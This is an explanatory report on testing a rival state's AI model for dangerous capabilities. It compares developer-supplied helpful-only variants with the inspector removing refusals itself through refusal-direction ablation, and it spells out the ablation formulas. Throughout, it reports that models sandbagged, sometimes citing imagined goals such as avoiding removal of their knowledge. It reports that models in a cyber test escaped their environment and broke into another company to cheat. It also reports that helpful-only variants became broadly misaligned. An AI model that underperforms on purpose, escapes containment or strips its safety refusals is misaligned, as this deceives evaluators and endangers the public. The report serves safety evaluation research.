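# Testing a rival's AI model for dangerous capabilities: helpful-only variants from the developer and refusal removal by the inspector

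## Why refusals distort dangerous capability tests

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can give real help with serious harm, such as growing a pathogen, making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and government institutes and other outside evaluators run their own. Most of the models tested are large language models, which their developers train to refuse harmful requests. These refusals protect the public, but when a model declines a question about a toxin, the tester does not know whether the model could have answered it.

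Testers usually deal with this by asking the developer for a helpful-only variant, a version trained to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. An inspector with access to the model's internal computations could instead suppress the refusals itself. The choice matters most when the inspector is a foreign or international body and the developer is a rival state's laboratory, which may have reasons to make its model look weaker than it is. There appears to be no public record of such an inspection, so claims about how one would go are inferences from voluntary testing of companies' models and from research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine.

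### What the tests measure

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno argues that a model's skill is dangerous only when it weakens some obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm. A model that can explain uranium enrichment brings a novice hardly any closer to a bomb, because it cannot supply centrifuges. A state with its own scientists and nuclear industry starts much closer, and what it lacks may well be know-how. Evaluators of a rival state's model therefore have to consider a well-equipped user.

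The domains that come up most often are biology, chemistry and cyber attack. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds radiological and nuclear risks, loss of human control over a model, and the manipulation of large populations. It is part of a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can use to meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act, and it covers only the duties for the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would have these duties, according to their statement at the start of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text.

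Some evaluations measure what people achieve with a model's help. In one biology study that Musheno describes, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on whether people completed several stages of the bench work.

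Other evaluations are automated and need no human participants. The tester gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a program grades the answers, often with a second language model as judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance on this kind of test. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. The main result is usually the percentage of tasks solved, and refusals can make it much lower than the model could achieve.

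### Refusal, blocking and inability

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers a request. Activations are the numbers the model computes from the weights as it processes a text, and they vary with the text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it for safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The production model is the version the developer deploys, including its safety training. The developer may also add filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and block some of them.

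A model can fail a task because it refused, because a filter blocked the request or the answer, or because it tried and lacked the ability. Each failure scores zero, but the remedies differ. The developer can switch off a filter without changing the model, but this won't stop refusals, because the tendency to refuse is in the weights. If the model lacks the ability, it will still fail after refusals and filters are removed.

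Testers can sometimes tell a refusal from a lack of ability by reading transcripts. Open refusals are easy to spot, and a program can search for their stock phrases. A model may also falsely claim that it can't do a task, which is harder to detect. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) studies such false claims, but in a setting where the presence of a software tool triggers them, for reasons unrelated to safety. Earlier work by Wester and colleagues, which the paper cites, separated denials based on policy from denials based on technical inability, but it took the model's stated reason at face value, which would be a serious weakness in an inspection.

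The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off and to check the transcripts of failed runs for subtle refusals. It concedes that there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals altogether.

Models also refuse some harmless requests. *When Tools Get in the Way* cites XSTest, which traced this effect to a surface resemblance between safe and unsafe prompts, and OR-Bench, which confirmed it across 80,000 prompts and 32 models. Testers of dangerous capabilities often use safe stand-ins for the real task, and a model may refuse a stand-in that resembles that task.

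### A worked example

Suppose an inspector gives a model 100 tasks. The model refuses 60 and solves 30 of the other 40. If refusals count as failures, its score is 30%. Its ability could be anywhere from 30%, if it could have solved none of the refused tasks, to 90% (30 + 60 out of 100), if it could have solved all of them. In general, with N tasks, S successes and R refusals, the ability lies between S/N and (S + R)/N. The gap between those figures is R/N, the refusal rate, so a larger test of the same kind would not narrow it.

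Leaving out the refused tasks gives a score of 30 out of 40, or 75%, but that figure holds for the whole set only if the refused tasks were about as hard for the model as the ones it attempted. There is little reason to expect this, because models refuse the tasks that look most harmful. The model's ability is 45% if those tasks are also the hardest and it could have solved 15 of the 60, but 85% if they are mostly simple factual questions on alarming subjects and it could have solved 55. An inspector with an alarm threshold of 50% could not tell from this test whether the model was above it.

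*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) reports that persuasion tests have no common protocol for handling refusals. A score that counts refusals as zero describes the model as deployed, while a score that excludes them describes the model when it complies. The first score is useful for a commercial product, since ordinary customers meet the same refusals. It is much less useful for a rival state's model, because the state's laboratory holds the weights and can train the refusals away for its own government's use. An inspector has to consider that version of the model too.

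### Why a score is only a lower bound

Even the 90% in the example rests on the assumption that the model cannot do the ten tasks it tried and failed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that current evaluations cannot establish this. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a failure may be due to a poor prompt, a missing tool or too few attempts.

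Their main example comes from cyber security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflow flaws, which are bugs that let a program write beyond the memory set aside for it. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies tools and organises the work in steps. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts, so an evaluator who relied on the original result would have underestimated it by a factor of twenty.

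Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability on a task, through prompts, tools, training or internal edits. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents it as a way to avoid underestimating what a model can do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches: prompting a helpful-only variant, often with a scaffold, and fine-tuning a model for the specific capability being tested. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete, and this applies to both approaches.

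Barnett and Thiergart allow a weaker standard for misuse. Evaluators need only be better at drawing out a model's abilities than the people who might misuse it, and need not find everything it could ever do. They think this is feasible against amateurs but doubtful against nation-states. In an inspection between rivals, the likely user is a nation-state that can call on the developer's own engineers, so the inspector's score may be some way below what that state can achieve with the model.

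The lower bound can also fail, because models sometimes score well without having the skill under test. They may have seen the questions in training, found a solution file in the test environment, or searched for the answers online. In an extreme case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models in a cyber security evaluation left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the test. Their score would have been weak evidence that they could do the set tasks, though the break-in was strong evidence of cyber ability. Even a genuine success is evidence only about tasks like those in the test, and performance in real-world use may be better or worse.

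Underperformance on a test can also be deliberate, whether the model does it on its own or its developer arranges it. This is called sandbagging, and researchers have shown that capable models will do it when instructed or fine-tuned to. A laboratory with a motive to understate its model's capabilities might only need to extend its safety training to more subjects. If the inspector counts refusals as failures, each extra refusal would lower the model's score while looking like caution.

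### What each method asks of the developer

An inspector needs a very different degree of access to remove a model's refusals than to ask the developer for a helpful-only variant. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that outside evaluators might receive into three depths. The last column of the table applies this scheme to refusals.

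| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do | Options for dealing with refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; test versions from earlier in training and a helpful-only variant; switch filters on or off | Test the helpful-only variant that the developer supplies |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities of its output words; observe activations | Watch the activations during a refusal, or try to train the refusals away |
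| White-box | View and change activations; fine-tune with a training objective of the evaluator's choice; examine the filters directly | Suppress refusals by editing activations |

Charnock and colleagues rank access by how far an evaluator can reach into a model. Removing refusals through the activations belongs in the bottom row, because the inspector has to change the model's internal states while it runs, not just observe them. Testing a helpful-only variant takes no more than a chat window, so it counts as the shallowest form of access. Yet the variant may be the most dangerous thing on the list to hand over, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyber attack.

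White-box access carries a different risk, because an evaluator who has the model's activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights) may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing that risk by having evaluators work on site, or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. If the interface also lets the inspector read and change activations, it provides hosted activation access. Their suggestion was meant for companies and their evaluators, and a laboratory that regards the inspector as an adversary would worry more about this risk.

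The European Code of Practice already partly provides for both methods. It says that evaluation teams should have adequate access, which may include activations, where appropriate, and the model version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists". Charnock and colleagues read this as including helpful-only variants in the minimum access outside evaluators should get. They consider white-box access beyond the current state of the art, and wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed model. The evidence that refusal removal works therefore comes from open-weight models.

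The two methods also differ in how much time they need. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators have often had far less. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators had about a week for Anthropic's 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed runs, and they propose more than 20 business days for white-box work. A one-week limit would probably hurt an inspector who has to develop and check an edit on an unfamiliar model more than one who receives a finished variant.

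The two methods can be compared on completeness, identity and trust. Completeness is how much of the ability behind the refusals a method brings out, and whether it damages the model's other abilities. Identity is whether the model under test is the one the developer declared, rather than a weaker substitute. Trust matters because each method relies at some point on a developer who would gain from a low score, and each requires that developer to expose something to a foreign inspector that it would rather keep private.

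## Helpful-only variants supplied by the developer

A developer can make a helpful-only variant by copying the model before safety training begins, by training the finished model to comply, or by training it to take on the character of an assistant that helps with everything. All three methods give the variant different weights from the production model, whereas switching off filters leaves the weights unchanged. Published accounts of testing often use "safeguards" to mean both trained refusals and filters.

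### How developers make a variant

A large language model begins as a base model, which has learned to continue text from a vast collection of documents but not to act as an assistant. Further training makes it helpful and skilled, and teaches it which requests to refuse. Each round of training adds a change to the weights. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the base model, the weights of the production model are

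θ(production) = θ₀ + Δ(help) + Δ(safety)

where Δ(help) is the total change from training for helpfulness and skill, and Δ(safety) is the total change from safety training. Developers may mix the two kinds of training, and then the split is less clean than the formula suggests.

The developer can make a helpful-only variant by copying the weights before safety training and finishing the helpfulness training on the copy. The variant's weights are θ₀ + Δ′(help), where the prime indicates that the same training has a somewhat different effect when it starts from different weights. The variant never goes through safety training, so the developer has nothing to undo. But it will lack any skills the production model gained during or after safety training, unless the developer also gives the variant the training that produced them.

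Even a helpful-only branch may refuse harmful requests. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, trained several open-weight base models to follow instructions using only harmless mathematics transcripts. The models also followed instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful requests. A likely reason is that base models' training data now includes many conversations in which AI assistants refuse requests.

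Fine-tuning the finished model gives the weights θ(production) + Δ(comply). In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests x with compliant answers y and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Both methods start with all the finished model's skills, but Δ(comply) is not simply −Δ(safety). The training only has to change the model's answers to the example requests, so it can leave much of the earlier safety training in place. The variant may still refuse requests that differ from the examples.

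Character training also changes the finished weights, but it uses broader material. The developer writes a constitution, which describes the assistant it wants, and trains the model on conversations about the constitution as well as on examples of compliance. It may also train on synthetic documents, which are generated texts that present the description of the assistant as established fact. The aim is a model that treats compliance as part of its own character and therefore also complies with requests the examples did not cover.

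Switching a model's filters is different from supplying a helpful-only variant. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* describes Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos as the same underlying model, with more permissive safeguards on Mythos, mainly in biology and cyber security. Both therefore share any refusals that Anthropic trained into the weights.

### What developers give to testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Developers "frequently" give it models with "reduced or removed safeguards", according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the broadest public statement about current practice. The announcement also covers new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI,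 and reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

That wording could describe a helpful-only variant or a production model with its filters off. It shows that American government testers often receive a more permissive version than the public does, but not how often they receive a model without trained refusals, or from which companies.

Anthropic has been more specific in its system cards, the reports that a developer publishes about its tests of a new model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's card on a check of the dangerous capability tests. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 test transcripts from a mixture of snapshots, which are copies of the weights saved during training: two partly trained ones, the final one and a helpful-only one. It then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade each transcript for signs of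 refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. Anthropic therefore did not assume that its test results were free of refusals, even though the mixture included a helpful-only snapshot.

For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score on each test. A score is at best a lower bound on ability, so the highest is the most informative. Reporting the highest also keeps frequent refusals by one version from lowering the result. It can overstate ability slightly, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, but in a safety test it is better to overstate ability than to understate it.

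The same card shows that very few refusals can change a conclusion. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable on its long virology tasks, which cover designing the steps for acquiring a pathogen. Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of them. If refused attempts count as zero and the score is an average over attempts, refusals in about one attempt in 400 would have lowered the score to the threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes different configurations for different purposes. To test how the model behaves as an agent, working through a task with software tools, Anthropic ran it without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model kept its own refusals, which are part of what this test measures. To test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a helpful-only variant, which did better than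 Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Anthropic describes this variant as having "reduced safety training", so it may still refuse some requests.

OpenAI has given outside testers a similar choice. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, both through an application programming interface (API), which lets a tester's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The name "railfree" suggests a model without guard rails, but it does not show whether OpenAI had changed the weights or only the filters. OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers (METR, 2026). A tester can search that reasoning for refusals and deliberate underperformance that do not show in the answer.

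Some published results leave the tested configuration unclear. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence reporting these figures applies the condition only to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does not show whether OpenAI tested both models in the same configuration.

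The public knows about these arrangements mostly through the developers. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. All of the testing was voluntary and was done by or for companies that wanted credible results.

### Faults in existing variants

The best evidence on the quality of helpful-only variants comes from Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, working in a research programme run with Anthropic. They studied helpful-only versions of three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) and two models derived from the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight Qwen series. Jinx-32B is a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B. The other is an "abliterated" version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, edited to remove an internal signal associated with refusal.

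Several of the faults found in helpful-only models would lower a capability score. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often refused harmful prompts, on the standard StrongREJECT collection and in several other tests. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so less often. The other models complied with almost everything.

When the user later questioned their harmful answers, Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 also often expressed regret and called the answers inappropriate. Khursheed and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had not learned helpful-only behaviour very deeply. A single question and answer would not reveal the problem, but a task lasting several hours might, because the model keeps rereading its earlier work and could disown it partway through.

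The sandbagging test used simple arithmetic. The model received a goal in its system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation), then found information suggesting that a high score would interfere with that goal. Helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The ordinary model often recognised the set-up as an evaluation and rejected it, while the variant reasoned openly that the assigned goal mattered more than accuracy. The other variants sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less, so helpful-only training does not generally increase sandbagging.

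A helpful-only variant that puts an assigned goal above accuracy would be a serious problem in an inspection. If the rival laboratory hosts the model, it may be able to add instructions that the inspector cannot see. Such instructions could easily make the variant underperform, without any change to the weights.

Other faults affect the variant's general behaviour. Jinx, the worst case, sometimes suggested dangerous or criminal actions in reply to harmless questions and expressed a desire for world domination. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour causes bad behaviour in unrelated areas. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 showed it much less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. OpenAI had already found the same problem with GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025)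 reports a misalignment score of 7% for the helpful-only version before further fine-tuning, and attributes it to the helpful-only training. Fine-tuning that version on some harmless datasets raised the score to as much as three times the original. Inspectors who fine-tune a variant to draw out a specific skill could therefore unintentionally make its behaviour worse.

Most of the variants, including helpful-only Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.5, also supported users' delusions. Training the models not to refuse seems to have also taught them not to contradict people. This could distort studies that measure how much a model helps a novice, since a model that agrees with a novice's mistakes gives less help than it could.

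Most of the variants kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they obeyed other system prompts. Khursheed and colleagues count this as a fault because it suggests a broken refusal mechanism rather than a general willingness to follow instructions. But an inspector might welcome it, since the developer could not easily restore the refusals with a hidden instruction.

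### Slanted answers after refusal removal

The Qwen results show that a model can withhold information without refusing. Alibaba trains its models not to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Khursheed and colleagues counted an answer as censored if the model either refused or answered in the Party's framing. One of them gave the percentages for each model in a reply under their post. The table splits the censored answers into refusals and slanted answers, with the refusal rate calculated by subtracting the slanted rate from the overall censorship rate.

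| Model | Refused, with reasoning | Slanted, with reasoning | Refused, without reasoning | Slanted, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 21.0% | 72.5% | 20.0% | 79.5% |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0% | 96.5% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Jinx-32B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 6.0% | 61.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 6.7% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
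| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The edit to Qwen3.5 removed every refusal but almost none of the censorship. The share of uncensored answers fell from 6.5% to 3.5% with reasoning on and rose from 0.5% to 8.5% with it off. The edited model gave slanted answers to nearly all the questions that the ordinary model had refused. The small figures for the Claude models should carry little weight, since the author warned that the margins of error were fairly large.

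A program that searches transcripts for refusals would have rated the edited model as fully compliant. An inspector can recognise a slanted political answer because the facts are available elsewhere, but cannot distinguish a deliberately wrong answer to a hard technical question from ignorance. If a laboratory trained its model to answer questions about weapons with plausible errors, an inspector who removed the refusals might get those errors and conclude that the model lacked the knowledge. The study tested only political subjects, so applying its findings to technical ones is an inference.

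### What better training repairs

Little is public about how developers made the existing variants, so Khursheed and colleagues trained their own to find out where the faults come from. They started from three finished models: Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their simplest recipe, called anti-refusal training, combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on examples of complying with harmful prompts. They added mathematics problems to preserve the models' general abilities.

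This recipe reproduced many of the faults. The models became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training went on, and very often expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers. As a control, the researchers repeated the supervised part with harmless examples instead. Those models still rarely complied with harmful requests and did not become severely misaligned, which suggests that the cause was the compliance examples rather than fine-tuning itself.

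The content of the examples also seems to matter. Khursheed and colleagues found that compliance examples from different sources caused different amounts of misalignment. In a comment under their post, another researcher reported that, in a week of similar experiments, neutral, plainly worded compliance caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic compliance. This evidence is informal, but it suggests that a developer could easily avoid some of this misalignment by using neutral examples.

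Although all the training was in English, the Qwen models also refused less often when the researchers asked about politically sensitive subjects in Chinese, and they complied at high rates with harmful prompts translated into Chinese. In some cases their answers became less slanted, even though the anti-refusal examples did not deal with censorship.

The researchers then tried character training, with a constitution that describes a helpful-only assistant. One version added conversations about the constitution to both the supervised and the reinforcement learning stages. The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimization, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The judge that scored the answers did not see the model's reasoning, so training did not directly reward reasoning that looked compliant.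 This makes the reasoning more useful as evidence of what the model was doing. The other version also trained the model on synthetic documents about its character between the two stages.

| Fault | After anti-refusal training | After character training |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Present, generally growing during training | Reduced |
| Regret after harmful answers | Very common | Reduced, and very rare with synthetic documents |
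| Help with harmful requests despite a system prompt to refuse | Present | Reduced |
| Censored answers in Qwen models | Reduced compared with the original models | Reduced further |
| Support for users' delusions | Present | Still common |
| Sandbagging on arithmetic | Lower than with synthetic documents | Significantly higher with synthetic documents |

Character training repaired most of the faults while keeping compliance with harmful prompts high. To check whether the misalignment was still present but hidden, the researchers gave the models harmful prompts and then asked questions designed to reveal power-seeking. The models trained on synthetic documents became slightly more misaligned after the harmful prompts, but remained far less misaligned than the other helpful-only models. The researchers also searched informally for other triggers and found none that worked consistently.

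The remaining sandbagging is the most worrying result for a capability test. Training on synthetic documents gave models the most consistent character, but it also made their scores less reliable in this test, because they underperformed on arithmetic more often than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only ones. They reasoned explicitly that doing the task well would hinder their assigned goal. Occasionally they did the same without an assigned goal and cited an imagined one, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge.

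A consistent character has another drawback in an inspection between rivals. The character-trained models were more likely to obey a system prompt that told them to refuse. This is an improvement for a developer, because the variant follows instructions properly, but it reopens the possibility that a rival who controls the system prompt could restore the refusals with hidden instructions.

Khursheed and colleagues also looked for signs of reluctance that the models' answers did not show. They trained probes, simple detectors that read activations, to recognise emotional states in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and applied them to the versions they had fine-tuned. Harmful answers activated the probes for guilt and desperation more than harmless ones did, but these readings generally stayed below those for positive states such as calm. They concluded that helpful-only training is probably not masking strong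 negative emotions. This is mildly reassuring, though a model could hold back on a task without any internal state resembling guilt.

### The case for using the developer's variant

An inspector can test a developer's variant without internal access, so the laboratory can keep the model's weights and activations private. METR (2026), for example, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 through an API over 10 business days. It ran five tasks, including a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The evaluation covered AI research and development, where refusals are probably less of a problem than in biology, but an inspector could also test a helpful-only variant through an API.

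The developer is also best placed to make a good variant. It has the training data and the earlier snapshots, and it knows which subjects its safety training covered. It can train the variant several times and correct faults between runs. Khursheed and colleagues' repairs all required control over training, which an inspector with only a chat window or an API does not have.

A variant also suits long agent tasks, because its compliance is part of the weights and it runs with the same software as the production model. Such tasks can reveal differences that shorter tests miss. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then asked each model to plan a 24-hour protein-design campaign with a $10,000 budget and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts, delivering 17 unranked designs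 in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck checking its own work. The test was small, but Anthropic used the result as part of its case that Opus 5 was less capable. In a campaign on a more dangerous subject, a single refusal partway through could have the same effect as a lack of skill.

These advantages depend on the developer wanting the variant to be good. The faults in the Anthropic and OpenAI variants arose at companies that showed no sign of wanting to understate their models' capabilities. A rival laboratory could produce a weak variant without sabotage, by using the crudest training recipe and making no repairs. If the inspector complained about leftover refusals, the laboratory could truthfully reply that American companies' variants have them too.

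An inspector can partly check a helpful-only variant without internal access. It can bring its own harmful prompts in several languages and count the refusals, and it can question the variant after a harmful answer to see whether it retracts it. It can also compare the variant with the production model on harmless tasks, where refusals don't affect the results and the two should score about the same. If the variant scored clearly lower, that would suggest that the training had damaged it or that the laboratory had supplied a weaker model. But a laboratory could still train a variant to comply with every request, match the production model on harmless tasks, and make errors only on the subjects the inspector came to test.

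## Removing refusals through access to a model's activations

An inspector who doubts the developer's helpful-only variant can instead test the production model with its refusals suppressed. The standard technique is refusal-direction ablation, in which the inspector finds a pattern in the activations that separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers, then subtracts that pattern while the model runs. The weights don't change, so the tested model differs from the deployed one only in the subtraction.

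### The principle

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer the token's activation is a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a vector. To find the refusal direction, the inspector runs the model on many requests that it refuses and many that it answers. If μ is the average activation on the refused requests and ν the average on the answered ones, the refusal direction is

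r = (μ − ν) / |μ − ν|

Dividing by the length of the difference, |μ − ν|, gives r a length of 1. Individual requests also differ in subject, length and tone, but averaging over many requests mostly cancels out those differences and leaves what the refused requests have in common.

The inspector then removes this direction from each activation h:

h′ = h − (h·r)r

The inner product h·r, which multiplies the matching numbers of h and r and adds the results, measures how far h extends along r. Subtracting (h·r)r from h gives h′, which has zero extent along r because h′·r = h·r − (h·r)(r·r) and r·r = 1.

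Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were μ = (10, 5) for refused requests and ν = (7, 1) for answered ones. Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). The refused average extends 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 10 along r, and subtracting 10r = (6, 8) leaves (4, −3). The answered average extends 5 along r, and subtracting 5r = (3, 4) also leaves (4, −3), so the difference between the averages can no longer trigger a refusal. Other differences remain. For example, a request with the activation (14, 2) also extends 10 along r, but it becomes (8, −6), which still differs from the averages.

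Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and ablation removes one of them. It also changes activations on requests the model would have answered anyway, such as (7, 1) in the example. If the model uses the same direction for another purpose, the edit will interfere with that too. *Beyond Refusal* (2026), which compares ordinary and edited versions of the same open-weight model on vulnerability analysis, adds a factor α to control the strength of the edit: h′ = h − α(h·r)r. With α = 1 the removal is complete, while with α = 0.5 the activation (10, 5) would move only to (7, 1).

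### The original experiments

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They tested it on 13 open-weight chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Their main test used 100 harmful instructions from the public JailbreakBench collection. The unedited models refused nearly all of them. Removing the refusal direction sharply reduced refusal rates, and the models gave unsafe answers.

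They also ran the experiment in reverse, adding the difference between the averages to the activations on 100 harmless instructions. The models began to refuse these too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction suppresses refusals and adding it produces them, so the direction seems to help cause refusals.

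A second test used 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and exposed a weakness that matters for inspections. The table gives the percentage of requests that the models answered harmfully.

| Model | No edit | Edited, with default system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
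| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama 2's default system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Qwen's does not. Arditi and colleagues suspect that ablation disables the trained refusals but leaves the model able to follow instructions, including an instruction to refuse. An inspector would therefore need to control the system prompt. Otherwise a laboratory could restore many of the refusals by adding a few lines to it, as it could with some helpful-only variants.

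General ability changed little. For the largest model in each family, scores moved by at most 1.5 percentage points on MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights has the same effect as editing the activations. Hobbyists who modify open-weight models usually make the permanent change, which they call "abliteration". The Qwen model that gave slanted political answers was modified this way. The method needs a few hundred sample requests but no training and no examples of harmful answers. An inspector could compute a direction quickly, even in a one-week visit, and would probably spend most of the time checking how the edit had changed the model.

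### One direction or several

Later work has complicated the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. Their program adjusted r until removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changed the answers to harmless ones. They found several such directions, and even whole cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, where the b's are directions at right angles to each other and the λ's are zero or positive but not all zero.

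Removing the optimised directions did less damage. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without any edit, 52.8 with the direction from averaging removed and 56.7 with the optimised one removed. Across the models tested, optimisation reduced the drop in score by 40% on average. Averaging evidently picks up something besides refusal. But finding an optimised direction requires gradients, so an inspector who wanted to use one would have to ask the laboratory for more access.

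Models also refuse for different reasons. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, from crime and hate speech to requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions overlapped but were clearly distinct. Even so, adding any of them made the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

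Removing a direction was more selective. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, safety refusals fell sharply, but the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. Removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. If a laboratory trained its model to claim that it cannot do a dangerous task, the model might therefore still make that claim after an edit based only on safety refusals. An inspector could reduce this risk by including false claims of inability among the sample refusals, provided it could recognise them.

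How closely the refusal direction matches the effect of training also varies between model families. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compares Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction with the main direction in which training shifted activations on harmful requests, beyond its effect on harmless ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.86 for a Gemma model and 0.77 for a Llama model, but only 0.50 for a Qwen model. An edit developed on one country's open-weight models may therefore not work equally well on another's.

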